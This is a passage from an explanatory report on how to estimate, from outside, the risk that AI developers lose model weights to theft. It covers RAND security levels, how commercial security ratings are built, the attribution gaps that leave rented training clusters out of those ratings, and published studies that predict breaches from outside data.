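# Estimating the Risk of Security Breaches and Model Weight Theft at AI Developers from Outside

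## What is being estimated, and why would anyone estimate it from outside?

Estimating the risk of weight theft from outside means judging, without access to an AI developer's internal systems, how likely the developer is to lose a copy of a model it keeps closed. A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from CBS News, describes them as billions of numerical parameters that represent what the model knows. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell only the use of the model.

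Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a closed model's weights. An outside-in assessment is a judgement of an organisation's security based only on what anyone can observe or read without its cooperation. Several companies already sell such judgements about ordinary businesses as security ratings, which are scores or grades computed from outside data. It is much less clear whether the same approach can provide useful information about weight theft.

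### What the thief gets

Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND whose terms are now common in this field, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost, along with the work of collecting data and refining methods, but still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (its layout before training). RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. These figures are for models of 2023 and 2024, but the gap between training and running costs matters more here than the exact amounts.

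A developer also cannot control how a stolen model is used. Thiergart (2025), the co-lead of a cross-industry task force on weight security, argued in the talk *Security* that this loss of control matters more than the lost intellectual property, since the new holder can remove the safety training and use the model for any purpose. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned their accounts. CBS News explains that this was possible partly because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees. A developer cannot cut off access in this way for someone who runs a stolen copy on their own machines.

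In an ordinary data breach, an intruder typically takes records about customers or staff, and the law often requires the firm to tell them. Weight theft involves one asset, may harm people who have no dealings with the developer, and leaves the original file in place. It also differs from the theft of access to a model, because a developer can cancel a stolen key but not a stolen copy of the weights. In one theft of access, in March 2026, attackers stole a key belonging to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 of free credits over three weeks, as SC Media reported in *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026).

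A developer can also imitate an existing model through distillation, which means training a new model on the existing one's outputs. According to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, the House Select Committee on China accepts that distillation can be legitimate but objects to it when it involves fraudulent accounts, proxy networks or breaches of the terms of service. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) attributes much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers to capabilities "extracted from American models". None of this requires anyone to have copied a weight file, because the imitator works through the product's normal interface. The imitator gets only an approximation of the original model and still has to pay for training.

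RAND uses a broader definition and counts distillation and model extraction among its 38 routes of attack. The narrower definition suits an estimate of security better, because the main defences against imitation, query limits and account checks, do little to stop an employee with a copy of the weights.

### The quantity to be estimated

The quantity is a probability with four blanks to fill in:

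P(developer *d* loses the weights of model *m* to an attacker of class *c* within period *t*)

The question "How secure is this company?" leaves three of the four unspecified, including the model. A company can protect one asset well and another badly, and may do so on purpose. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider it reasonable for a developer to protect its weights against leading state agencies but its research methods only against lone professional hackers. The weights may also be stored in several places. RAND lists training clusters, research environments, internal tools, the public-facing service and customers' own premises. A thief needs only one neglected copy, however good the company's security is elsewhere.

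The length of the period matters because attackers can try again. Suppose that each attempt against a developer has a 5% chance of success and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The number of attempts depends on how much attackers want the model, so a well-defended company with the world's best model could face a higher risk of theft than a careless one whose model nobody wants.

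An estimate has to specify how capable the attacker is, usually on RAND's scale. The scale sorts operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. The figures below are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
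| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with access | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and their equals | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

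The weakest attacker on the scale is a hobbyist who tries the same well-known software flaw on thousands of companies to find those that haven't installed the update. SL1 should stop this person with reasonably prompt updates, multifactor login and the protections that come with any large cloud provider. The strongest attacker is an intelligence service that has made one particular model a national priority, and can bribe staff, tamper with equipment before delivery and use software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND's SL5 benchmark for defending against this attacker is to keep the weights, except those in production use, on a completely isolated network, with supervised access for everyone and eight independent layers of security. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5.

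A security level is not a probability. RAND defines an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers, but attaches no number to "likely". Its definition of SL5 is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against all attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Converting a level into a probability is therefore least certain for the attackers that governments worry about most.

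### Who wants an estimate, and why the developers do not supply it

Governments have the most obvious use for an estimate. They must decide whether to require a given level of protection, whether to offer a developer help from their own security services, and whether to plan as though a rival state already had the model. Thiergart suggested offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to developers that reach the higher levels of protection. A government running such a scheme would need a way to tell which developers qualify.

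Insurers need an estimate to set premiums and coverage limits. Investors want to know whether the model weights behind a company's valuation could be stolen. Most customers care less about the weights than about the documents they send to the model, so an estimate of ordinary breach risk may serve them better. Customers that host a copy of the model on their own premises are an exception, because a thief could take the weights from there. Researchers who forecast AI development need to estimate how long a company will keep a lead in capability, and rival developers have a financial interest in the same question.

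All of them would do better with the developer's own records. RAND accepts that developers have good reasons to keep these private, since they hold context that they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". Sharing it could be irresponsible because a precise account of the defences is also a guide for an attacker, and RAND's own SL4 benchmark calls for developers to designate the sensitive details of their weight security. It could also be ineffective, because a list of controls means little to a reader who does not know how the systems fit together. Developers presumably have a commercial reason too, since a company that admits to a weakness may lose customers to one that has the same weakness and says nothing.

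As a result, even well-connected people guess. In May 2025 Thiergart put most leading developers at around the end of SL2 and the beginning of SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. Thiergart described this as a personal estimate of something "not publicly stated anywhere". RAND objects to leaving the matter to the developers because one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company.

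### How to tell a good estimate from a bad one

Five measures recur in research on predicting breaches, and one invented example illustrates them all. At the start of a year, a model flags 25 of 100 organisations as risky. During that year, 10 of the 100 suffer a breach.

| | Breached | Not breached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

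The base rate is the share of comparable organisations that suffer a breach in the period, here 10%. The true positive rate is the share of breached organisations that the model flagged, 7 out of 10, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of unbreached organisations that it flagged, 18 out of 90, or 20%. Even with these respectable rates, 18 of the 25 flagged organisations had no breach. For an organisation about which nothing else specific is known, a flag raises the probability of a breach from 10% to 28%.

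AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen breached organisation above a randomly chosen unbreached one. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. The example has 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. The model flagged only the breached organisation in 504 of them (7 × 72), only the unbreached one in 54 (3 × 18), and both or neither in the remaining 342. Counting each tie as half a success gives 675 out of 900, an AUC of 75%.

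Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model gives every flagged organisation a 28% chance of a breach and every other organisation 4%, it is perfectly calibrated in this sample, because 7 of the 25 flagged organisations and 3 of the other 75 had a breach. Doubling both probabilities, to 56% and 8%, would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged but make every probability twice what it should be. A customer could still use the doubled probabilities to choose between two suppliers, but an insurer could not rely on them to set a premium.

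An analyst can get a rough base rate for ordinary breaches by counting them, but this hardly works for weight theft, because there are only a handful of leading developers and too few confirmed cases to yield a frequency. The public record also underrepresents attacks by well-resourced states. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the such attacks they knew about had never become public.

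### What an outsider can look at

Outside-in assessments draw on three kinds of technical evidence. Network exposure is the set of an organisation's machines and services reachable from the internet. Configuration is how well the organisation has set them up, for instance whether the software is current, the encryption is sound and a login is required. Automated scans detect much of this. RAND, citing a public survey, reported that such scans found known vulnerabilities or other security issues on about 40% of websites. Breach history is the record of disclosed incidents.

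METR's case involves all three. A researcher's server was reachable from the internet, which is exposure. A bug had switched off its authentication, a configuration fault that an outsider might have noticed before the attackers did. The theft of the key is part of METR's breach history only because METR chose to publish it. In a second incident, in May 2026, attackers probed METR's public systems to try to reach frontier models. At the time, METR had accidentally left open a way to query unpublished evaluation data. According to SC Media, METR found no evidence that anyone had used this opening, but an outsider who had spotted it could not have known that.

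Public documents are a fourth kind of evidence about AI developers. Several companies publish safety frameworks that tie a model's capabilities to the protection it should have, often by naming the attackers that the protection must stop. These frameworks are more relevant to weight theft than any website scan, because they concern the weights themselves and the attackers who might steal them. But they record only what a company has committed to do, and RAND noted in 2024 that they did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

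## How is a security score built from data anyone can collect?

A rating company starts with an organisation's name and finds the internet addresses and domains that belong to the organisation. The company observes these from outside and sorts the observations into risk vectors, each of which is one externally measured indicator, such as the share of servers with faulty certificates. It then adjusts for the organisation's size and uses weights to combine the results into a numerical score.

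*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) applies most of this process to real organisations and reports the statistics. Its data came from Bitsight, a rating company where Jacobs worked at the time, and contained 3.2 billion measurements of nearly 37,000 organisations in 2015. The paper tests whether the kinds of indicators used in security scores are associated with infected computers, but it does not calculate an overall score.

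### Finding and observing an organisation

A machine on the internet has an IP address, a number that other machines send data to. A domain is a name, such as example.com, that people use in place of the number. For the 2015 data, a Bitsight researcher started from an organisation's main domain and used news reports and financial filings to identify the subsidiaries it fully owned. The researcher then searched routing data and the regional internet registries, which record who holds each block of addresses. A second researcher checked the result. Bitsight used this process to link 1.8 billion addresses, 42% of those in the IPv4 numbering system, to 36,982 organisations.

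Rating companies then send queries to each address to find out which ports are open (a port is a numbered entry point for one kind of service) and which software versions are running. They also operate sensors that record suspicious traffic. SecurityScorecard, a competitor of Bitsight, scans more than 3.9 billion addresses every ten days across more than 1,400 ports. Bitsight (2026) draws on over 100 data sources and does not try to break into anything. All of this data comes from outside the organisation being rated, but some of it is not public, and many of Bitsight's data suppliers work exclusively with Bitsight. An independent analyst could repeat the scans much more easily than the traffic monitoring.

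### What each indicator reveals

Certificates are among the easiest things to check. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the genuine server and set up an encrypted connection using a protocol called TLS. An expired certificate or obsolete encryption shows that the server has been poorly maintained, but it is only weak evidence of anything worse. Edwards and colleagues thought TLS faults were unlikely to cause a measurable number of malware infections. Certificate faults are also very common. Fesenko, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models*, scanned public web servers listed in December 2024 and found untrusted certificates at 11.7 million addresses, more than 40% of the total.

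An exposed database or remote-access service is more serious, because an attacker can reach it directly. In *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology*, Sohval (2024), SecurityScorecard's vice president for data science, recommends that organisations take such services off the public internet and put them behind a virtual private network, which admits only authorised users. This advice covers Remote Desktop, a Windows tool for controlling a computer from elsewhere. A scan shows that a service responds, but often not how strong its password is or what data it holds, so a database of test records can look the same as one of research results.

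Email settings show how easily someone could forge the organisation's address. The best-known setting, SPF, is a public list of the servers allowed to send email for a domain, and forgery is easier without it. SPF is a weaker guide to whether the organisation's own staff would fall for a fraudulent message, since an attacker can avoid it by registering a domain that looks similar. Bitsight monitors such lookalike domains but leaves them out of its rating. A company can also score well with little effort. According to Bitsight's *How is the Diligence Risk Category Calculated*, a company with three domains and an effective SPF record on each receives an A for this indicator.

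Patching speed is the time an organisation takes to fix serious flaws after they are published. Outside scans give direct evidence of it for machines that face the internet, but only indirect evidence for the machines behind them. A company that leaves its public servers unpatched for months probably neglects its internal ones too, but there may still be old machines behind fully patched public servers. No scan can check for flaws that only the attacker knows about.

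Blacklisted addresses come closest to direct evidence that someone has already broken in. Many of them belong to botnets, networks of infected machines that an attacker controls remotely. Researchers find these machines by registering domains that the malware contacts and recording which addresses connect. Public blacklists also include addresses that send spam, host malware or scan other machines. Fesenko and colleagues used a service that combines 157 of these lists and typically contains more than a million addresses on a given day. A listing shows that some machine behind the address was involved in suspicious activity. Because a whole office can share one address, the listing may not show which machine it was or whether that machine had access to anything important.

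Leaked credentials are usernames and passwords that criminals have stolen from other websites and that seem to belong to an organisation's staff. A working password could let an attacker in without any of the faults above. Bitsight nevertheless leaves leaked credentials out of its rating because, it says, many websites never verify users' email addresses, so it is hard to establish that a leaked record belongs to an employee. Sohval lists leaked credentials as informational, so they do not affect SecurityScorecard's score either. An analyst who cares about stolen logins therefore has to look at the underlying findings.

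### Adjusting for size

Large organisations have more machines and so more faults. Edwards and colleagues corrected for this by dividing infections and shared files by the number of employees. For certificates and exposed services, they used proportions, such as the percentage of an organisation's TLS services with an error. Bitsight's *Normalization* describes a similar system, which adjusts infections for the number of employees and most configuration faults for the number of findings. If Bitsight does not know how many people a company employs, it assumes 100, so a company with 1,000 employees would look ten times as infected as it should.

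SecurityScorecard compares each organisation with others that have a similar number of internet addresses. An organisation with no detected faults of a given type scores 0 for that type, one with the average number for its size scores 1, and scores above 1 are worse than average. Sohval's example is a company with three open resolvers, which are misconfigured servers that attackers can use to flood a target with traffic. Only 12% of organisations of similar size have any, and those that do have two on average. The number of faults does not rise in proportion to size, so SecurityScorecard fits a curve to the data for each type of fault.

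In some industries, headcount is a poor guide to the number of machines an organization has. Edwards and colleagues point out that it leaves out students on a university's network and customers on a telecoms network. An AI developer may similarly have a modest staff but a very large number of computers.

### What went together with infections

Edwards and colleagues measured infections using data on 120 botnets, which included over 650 million infection days in 2015. An infection day is one address infected on one day. About two thirds of the organisations had no recorded infections. For the rest, the researchers calculated Spearman's correlation between each indicator and the number of infections per employee. This measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

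| Indicator | Correlation with infections per employee |
|---|---|
| Files shared through BitTorrent, per employee | 0.725 |
| Share of TLS services with configuration errors | 0.176 |
| Share of TLS services with certificate errors | 0.174 |
| Share of exposed services that are risky, such as databases and Remote Desktop | 0.138 |
| Share of exposed services that are reasonable, such as encrypted web pages | −0.151 |

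File sharing correlates with infection rates much more strongly than the other indicators, which correlate only weakly. With so many organisations in the data, even the weak correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but a correlation of 0.17 is little help in predicting any single organisation's infection rate. A model combining all the indicators explained 46% of the variation in infection rates (the paper's discussion gives 49%), and file sharing presumably accounts for most of that.

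The paper's most striking number is that organisations with file sharing had 318 times as many infections per employee as those without, other things being equal. This needs some care. The relevant part of the model is

log(*b*) = −5.763 *t*₀ + 0.841 log(*t*) + other terms

Here *b* is infections per employee, *t* is shared files per employee, and *t*₀ is 1 if the organisation shares no files, in which case the log(*t*) term drops out, and 0 otherwise. The figure of 318 is e^5.763, the ratio of the infection rate at an organisation that shares one file per employee to the rate at one that shares none. Hardly any organisation shares that much. Among those that share any files, 90% had fewer than 0.02 per employee, and at 0.02 the model gives a ratio of about 12 (318 × 0.02^0.841). That is still a much larger difference than the one for certificates, where an organisation with no errors had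 an infection rate roughly 15% below that of one with errors on a quarter of its TLS services.

Contrary to expectation, organisations with at least one infection had slightly fewer TLS configuration errors than organisations with none. Among organisations that had infections, though, those with more errors tended to have more infections. The researchers suspect that zero is an unrealistic threshold, since hardly any organisation goes a year without an infection. File sharing mattered in every industry, but the TLS indicators were significant in only a handful.

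Edwards and colleagues argue that these faults and infections have a common cause, which they call security immaturity: an organisation that doesn't notice an expired certificate probably doesn't notice an infected laptop either. They don't claim that the faults cause the infections, since an expired certificate on a web server doesn't put malware on a laptop. File sharing may be an exception, because the researchers cite work that found malware in as many as 35% of BitTorrent files, so some infections could have come directly from the downloads.

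If the common-cause explanation is right, an organisation can improve its score by renewing its certificates without becoming much safer. The explanation also depends on the organisation maintaining its important machines with the same care as the ones outsiders can see. That is reasonable to assume of a company with a single IT department, but less so of an AI developer that protects its weights more carefully than its website.

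Botnet infections are also very different from weight theft. Edwards and colleagues briefly examined a small set of data breaches and found that breached organisations were more likely to have file sharing and botnet activity, but they described this finding as preliminary.

### Weights and the final number

Bitsight currently combines 26 risk vectors. Diligence, the category that covers certificates, open ports, email settings and patching, makes up 70.5% of the rating. Signs of compromised machines make up 27%, and user behaviour, which means file sharing, makes up 2.5%. The percentages change a little between editions, and an undated Bitsight help page gives 71.5%, 26% and 2.5%. File sharing was the strongest indicator in the 2015 data but has the smallest weight in the rating. Bitsight wants the rating to track security incidents in general, including breaches, and what predicted botnet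 infections well in 2015 may not predict breaches well now.

For each risk vector, Bitsight ranks almost all the organisations it rates and turns the ranking into a grade from A to F. It then multiplies each result by the vector's weight, adds them up and converts the total to a scale from 250 to 900, though it currently uses only 300 to 820. It rounds down to the nearest ten, to avoid suggesting more precision than the data support, and adjusts the rating for past security incidents. The effect of an infection or a breach fades with time. A configuration fault usually stops counting as soon as Bitsight can confirm the repair. If Bitsight can't confirm a change, the old finding continues to count for 60 days.

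A rating is a relative measure because the grades depend on ranking. If every organisation halved its faults, the ratings would stay roughly the same, although everyone would presumably be safer. The ratings would also stay roughly the same if attackers became twice as good at breaking in. A rating of 750, for example, therefore does not correspond to any fixed probability of weight theft. Bitsight accepts that its ratings are relative, on the grounds that security is hard to measure in absolute terms and that ranking keeps the ratings stable.

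SecurityScorecard weights each type of fault by how strongly it is associated with breaches. To set these weights, SecurityScorecard (2024) compared 16,583 breaches with the same number of unbreached organisations with a similar range of sizes. It excluded breaches caused by employee theft, stolen laptops and accidental disclosure. This makes sense because the score uses faults on internet-facing machines, which have little to do with a dishonest employee. However, the score therefore doesn't measure the risk from insiders, who may already have access to a model's weights.

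### Whose address is it?

All of these calculations depend on attribution, which means working out which addresses, domains and accounts belong to which organisation. Attribution is probably the largest source of error for an organisation that rents most of its computers. A rating company can attribute a machine to the wrong organisation or fail to attribute it to anyone. Wrong attributions are easier to discover, because the rated organisation can see the machine in its report and complain. It has less reason to report a faulty machine that the rating company has missed.

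*Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) explains why records of who owns which internet addresses are incomplete. No worldwide directory lists the owner of every address. The regional registries often record only the internet provider that received a block of addresses, not the smaller organisation that uses them. Larger organisations may have their own entries but don't have to keep them up to date. Companies also buy and sell one another, hold addresses through subsidiaries and register them under different names, and cloud providers rapidly move addresses between customers. The paper avoids the problem by scoring the technologies on an organisation's website, which requires only a domain name but limits the analysis to the website.

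Sohval writes that attribution "can never be 100% accurate" because addresses at cloud and internet providers can change hands daily or even hourly. Sohval reports that typically fewer than 5% of the domains SecurityScorecard attributes to an organisation are wrong, and also cites an outside assessment that found fewer than 1%. Both figures count only domains that SecurityScorecard wrongly included, so they don't measure how many it missed.

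The same limitation applies to an audit by Fesenko and colleagues, who had too many organisations to match by hand. They wrote software that standardised the names in the registries, grouped similar ones and matched them to the names of organisations that had suffered an incident. They then checked a random sample of 148 proposed matches and found that 133 were right and 15 attached an organisation to someone else's addresses, a precision of 90% (95% confidence interval 84% to 94%). The audit did not measure how many addresses the software missed. The researchers describe their matching as conservative, and conservative matching usually makes fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

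Bitsight says that small corrections to its maps of companies' machines usually leave a rating unchanged, and are otherwise as likely to raise it as to lower it. This is plausible when the missing machines are few, random and similar to the rest, but it offers little reassurance when they are all of one kind, such as the rented computers a developer uses to train its models.

### When the training cluster is missing

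Many AI developers train models in data centres owned by a cloud provider or another partner, but ratings can still cover some of what a developer rents. Bitsight's *IP Address & CIDR Block Mapping Process* says the company can attribute an address to its user through public registries, routing data, domain names that point to the address, or a certificate containing only that user's domains. Bitsight does not attribute addresses that several companies share or that often change hands. Palo Alto Networks' *Network mapping* says registration data is not useful for cloud-hosted machines, so the company's scanning product finds them through domains and certificates. These methods work well for a public website on a rented server, because people find the website by its domain name, but they may miss a training cluster, which doesn't need a public name.

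Suppose a developer has 100 internet-facing services at addresses that clearly belong to it, including its website, documentation and mail servers. A scan finds faults in two of them, or 2%, which gives the developer a good grade. The grade leaves out another 20 internet-facing services on the cluster where the developer trains its models, which is in a cloud provider's data centre. Eight of these services have faults, including a remote-login server with access to the storage that holds the weights. Counting both groups gives faults in 10 of 120 services, or 8.3%, about four times the share used for the grade.

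The rating company has probably scanned the faulty server, because it scans nearly every address, but it has no way to link the server to the developer. The registry and the routing data both point to the cloud provider. The developer's engineers connect using the IP address, so none of the developer's domains leads to the server, and the server's certificate does not contain the developer's name.

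The fault may not count against the cloud provider either. Edwards and colleagues warned that cloud services could make a customer's network look smaller than it is and the provider's look larger. This was unfair to providers, which have limited control over what their customers do. In 2022 Bitsight began working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a way to identify machines that customers are responsible for securing, and it now leaves such machines out of the ratings of thousands of service providers. Although each rule is sensible by itself, together they can leave a rented training cluster out of both the developer's rating and the provider's.

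Even with a complete list of machines, the score might barely change. If the remote-login server were the only faulty service on the cluster, the developer would have 3 faults in 120 services, or 2.5% instead of 2%. Rating companies count severe faults more heavily, but a scan cannot show that this server leads to the model weights.

If a developer belongs to a cloud company, as Google's AI business does, its training machines may well fall within the parent's footprint, but the rating then covers the parent's whole business, most of which has nothing to do with model weights. Companies can also influence what a rating covers. Bitsight's *Control and Responsibility for IP Addresses and Domains* (2019) allows any organisation to create a "Primary Rating" that excludes infrastructure it controls but does not consider its responsibility. Anyone relying on such a rating needs to check what the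 organisation has excluded.

An analyst can recover some of the missing information from Bitsight, which shows its users the machines it excludes from a provider's rating and any faults it has found on them. Someone who knew which addresses the developer rents could look them up, but the developer or the provider would usually have to supply that list. Finding no internet-facing machines on the list would also be useful, because a well-isolated cluster should have none. Without the list, an analyst can't use the developer's rating to distinguish an isolated cluster from an exposed one that nobody has linked to the developer, because neither affects the rating.

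## How well do outside measurements predict breaches in published research?

To test whether outside measurements predict breaches, researchers compare victims from public lists of incidents with organisations that have no reported incident. They collect outside data on both groups, train a model to tell them apart, and try it on organisations they left out of the training.

The published AUCs range from about 70% to 98%, where chance is 50%. The highest figures come from studies in which the breached organizations differed from the comparison group in obvious ways, or researchers took some measurements after the breaches. An AUC therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers chose the comparison group and when they collected the data.

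### Network faults and blacklists

*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) used 258 outside measurements to predict which organisations would suffer an incident. Later researchers still compare their results with this study. Five of the measurements each give the share of an organisation's systems with a particular configuration fault, such as an untrusted certificate. Another 180 are daily counts, over 60 days, of the organisation's addresses on blacklists for spam, phishing and scanning. A further 72 summarise how those counts rose and fell, for instance how long they stayed high before the organisation cleaned up the problem. The last is the organisation's size, measured in internet addresses.

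The model was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. The researchers collected more than 1,000 incidents from August 2013 to December 2014, trained the model on the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The model flagged 90% of the victims and 10% of the non-victims. The rates were 96% and 10% for incidents from one database, and 80% and 5% for incidents from another. In the largest database, accuracy held up when the researchers extended the forecast from one month to a year.

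Untrusted certificates contributed more to the model than any other configuration fault. But when the researchers used each kind of measurement alone, configuration faults predicted incidents worst and summaries of blacklist activity predicted them best. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because an organisation's habits change more slowly than the threats it faces, which fits the idea of security immaturity.

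Most of the incidents in these results were attacks on websites. In the largest database, the researchers counted 368 attacks on web applications and only 16 cases of cyber-espionage, and they left out physical theft and deliberate misuse by staff. Two members of Liu's team were also affiliated with a company called QuadMetrics, and the paper proposes vendor checks and insurance as business uses for the method.

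Fesenko and colleagues later rebuilt the 2015 model with more than ten times as many incidents. They tested how well it predicted an incident within 30 days, using 7,120 records of organisations that suffered an incident and 9,834 of organisations that did not. The original method gave an AUC of 74.4%. Replacing the random forest with a neural network raised this to 77.5%.

Liu and colleagues did not report an AUC, but flagging 90% of victims and 10% of non-victims gives an AUC of 90% if ties count as half. The reconstruction's AUC was therefore about 15 points lower. By then, at least four of the eleven original blacklists had closed, and one of the five configuration faults had become too rare to use. The reconstruction also used software rather than people to match organisations to addresses, which introduces errors, and its comparison group was much harder to tell apart from the victims.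 Nobody can tell from these results how much each change contributed, but the lower figure is probably the better guide to how well network data can predict breaches now.

### News, websites and tweets

Network data may show how easy an organisation is to attack, but not whether anyone wants to attack it. Fesenko and colleagues tried to estimate that motivation from news articles and podcasts. Their system used six questions about each organisation, such as whether its country was in conflict with others and whether it had recently attracted public attention. For each question, it retrieved up to five passages from the previous nine months. A language model, Llama 2, converted the passages into a list of numbers, and a classifier trained on past incidents turned those numbers into a risk score. They chose an old model partly because its training data ended before 2024 and so could not include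 reports of the test incidents, which were from 2024 and 2025.

The table gives the AUCs for the two forecasting periods. The news figures include statistics on conflicts and media attention in each country.

| Data used | Incident within 30 days | Incident within one year |
|---|---|---|
| Network data (neural network) | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| News | 72.1% | 70.2% |
| Both | 81.3% | 78.6% |

Adding news to the network data improved the 30-day forecast by 3.8 points but the one-year forecast by only 1.3, presumably because current political tensions are more useful for predicting a month ahead than a year ahead.

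The news-based model also caught a larger share of the attacks by states and political activists than of those by criminals. This may matter for weight theft, because states are the hardest attackers to stop. But the researchers could compare only true positive rates, since an organisation that nobody attacked has no attacker type. If the model flags most organisations in a country at war, it will catch the state attacks there but also flag many organisations that nobody attacks. There is some reason to suspect this, since the monthly number of incidents correlated with the volume of media mentions of the country in both Ukraine (0.62) and Russia (0.56).

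The model best predicted attacks motivated by sabotage and protest, which are usually meant to be noticed. A state that steals model weights would probably want to keep the theft secret, and its timing might be unrelated to that month's news.

Sarabi and colleagues predicted security incidents from the technologies used on organisations' websites, such as publishing systems, advertising trackers and security services. An automated browser visited each website and recorded these technologies. It found 55 on the website of the genetic testing company 23andMe, for example. The researchers turned the records into 1,013 features. Their model had an AUC of 92.3% on general incidents (malware, hacking and social engineering) and 86.7% on ransomware attacks.

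Accuracy fell when the researchers trained the model on one set of incidents and tested it on the other. A model trained on general incidents had an AUC of 79.3% on ransomware, and a model trained on ransomware had an AUC of 84.9% on general incidents. The passage of time mattered less, since the model trained on ransomware attacks from 2022 and 2023 did about as well on attacks from the first seven months of 2024. A model seems to work best on the kind of incident it was trained on, which is discouraging for predicting weight theft, because there are too few known cases to train one.

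Some of the features have an obvious connection with security. For example, using Cloudflare, a service that can protect websites from attack, lowered the estimated risk on average. Other features have no obvious connection, such as using Siteimprove, a web analytics tool. This raised the estimated risk, presumably more because of who uses Siteimprove than because of any weakness in the tool.

*STRisk* (Hammouchi, Nejjari and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest AUC. It covers 3,811 US organisations, 795 of which had reported a hacking breach between January 2016 and September 2019. Technical data such as open ports, expired certificates and blacklisted addresses gave an AUC of 86.3%. Adding each organisation's industry, its size and what people posted about it on Twitter raised the AUC to 98.4%. There are good reasons to doubt that a real forecast would do as well.

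### Who is in the comparison group?

A model can separate victims from non-victims using only the type of organisation. Fesenko and colleagues trained a simple model on organisations' names alone, and it reached an AUC of 81.5%. Words such as "hospital" and "university" pointed to victims, while "Beijing" and "cable" pointed to non-victims. Hospitals and universities often appear in incident databases, but Chinese organisations rarely do, probably because of differences in disclosure.

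The researchers then made the task harder by giving priority to non-victims that the names-only model had mistaken for victims. They also added organisations that had suffered an incident, but at least a year before or after the date in question. An organisation could therefore appear once as a victim and once as a non-victim, so a model could not succeed just by learning that universities get attacked. This is the fairest comparison group in any of these studies, and it probably explains part of the lower accuracy. The final AUC of 81.3% is almost the same as the names-only model's, but it is a stronger result because names had become much less useful for prediction.

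Liu and colleagues had no such safeguard, and chose their comparison group at random from about 2.9 million sets of addresses in the internet registries, many of which presumably belong to small and obscure organisations. As an illustration, they applied their model to five of the largest breaches of 2014. It would have flagged Sony Pictures, eBay, Home Depot and a hosting company that JPMorgan Chase used, but it narrowly missed the retailer Target.

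These five victims are household names with large networks, unlike a random entry in a registry. The model flagged four of them and only one non-victim in ten, but that doesn't show it had detected something wrong at Home Depot. Showing that would have required a comparison with other large retailers that had no breach.

Industry can account for much of the accuracy too. Sarabi and colleagues tested a model whose only input was which of 20 broad sectors an organisation belonged to. Its AUC on general incidents was 90.7%, nearly as high as the 92.3% for the model that used all the website technologies. This is mainly because educational institutions make up a large share of that incident database, while the comparison group contains many more information companies. In such a dataset, any technology that universities favour will look like a sign of risk.

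The website technologies add predictive information beyond the sector. Using them alongside the sector raised the AUC from 90.7% to 94.9% for general incidents and from 80.6% to 89.5% for ransomware. Some of that information may concern an organisation's size or fame, because the victims came from databases that favour larger organisations, while the comparison group came from a list of a million popular websites. The researchers tried to remove personal blogs and similar sites by requiring a privacy policy, but small businesses with a privacy policy could have remained in the comparison group.

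Sarabi and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that size and industry are real parts of cyber risk, since attackers prefer some kinds of target. This is a fair answer for an insurer with customers in many industries, but less helpful to someone who already knows the industry and wants to know which of two similar companies is safer.

Business details raise the same difficulty. A 2016 study by Sarabi, Naghizadeh and two others used an organisation's sector, number of employees, region and web traffic. Hammouchi and colleagues list it with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 11%. But Liu and colleagues, who include all four of the study's researchers, describe it as estimating which type of incident an organisation would suffer if it had one. Such an estimate is useful for deciding what to defend against, but it doesn't give the probability of an incident.

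Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK*, a 2021 review of research on measuring cyber risk, that simple statistical relationships between security and harm can be spurious. For example, Hammouchi and colleagues mention a study by Sen and Borle in which organisations that invested more in security had a higher risk of a breach. This is probably because organisations with more to steal attract more attacks and also spend more on defence, not because the spending caused breaches.

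The same thing could happen with AI developers. Those with the most valuable models have the strongest reason to invest in security, but they are also the most attractive targets. If the best-defended developers also had the most breaches, a predictive model trained on their history might associate good security with a higher risk of a breach.

### When were the measurements taken?

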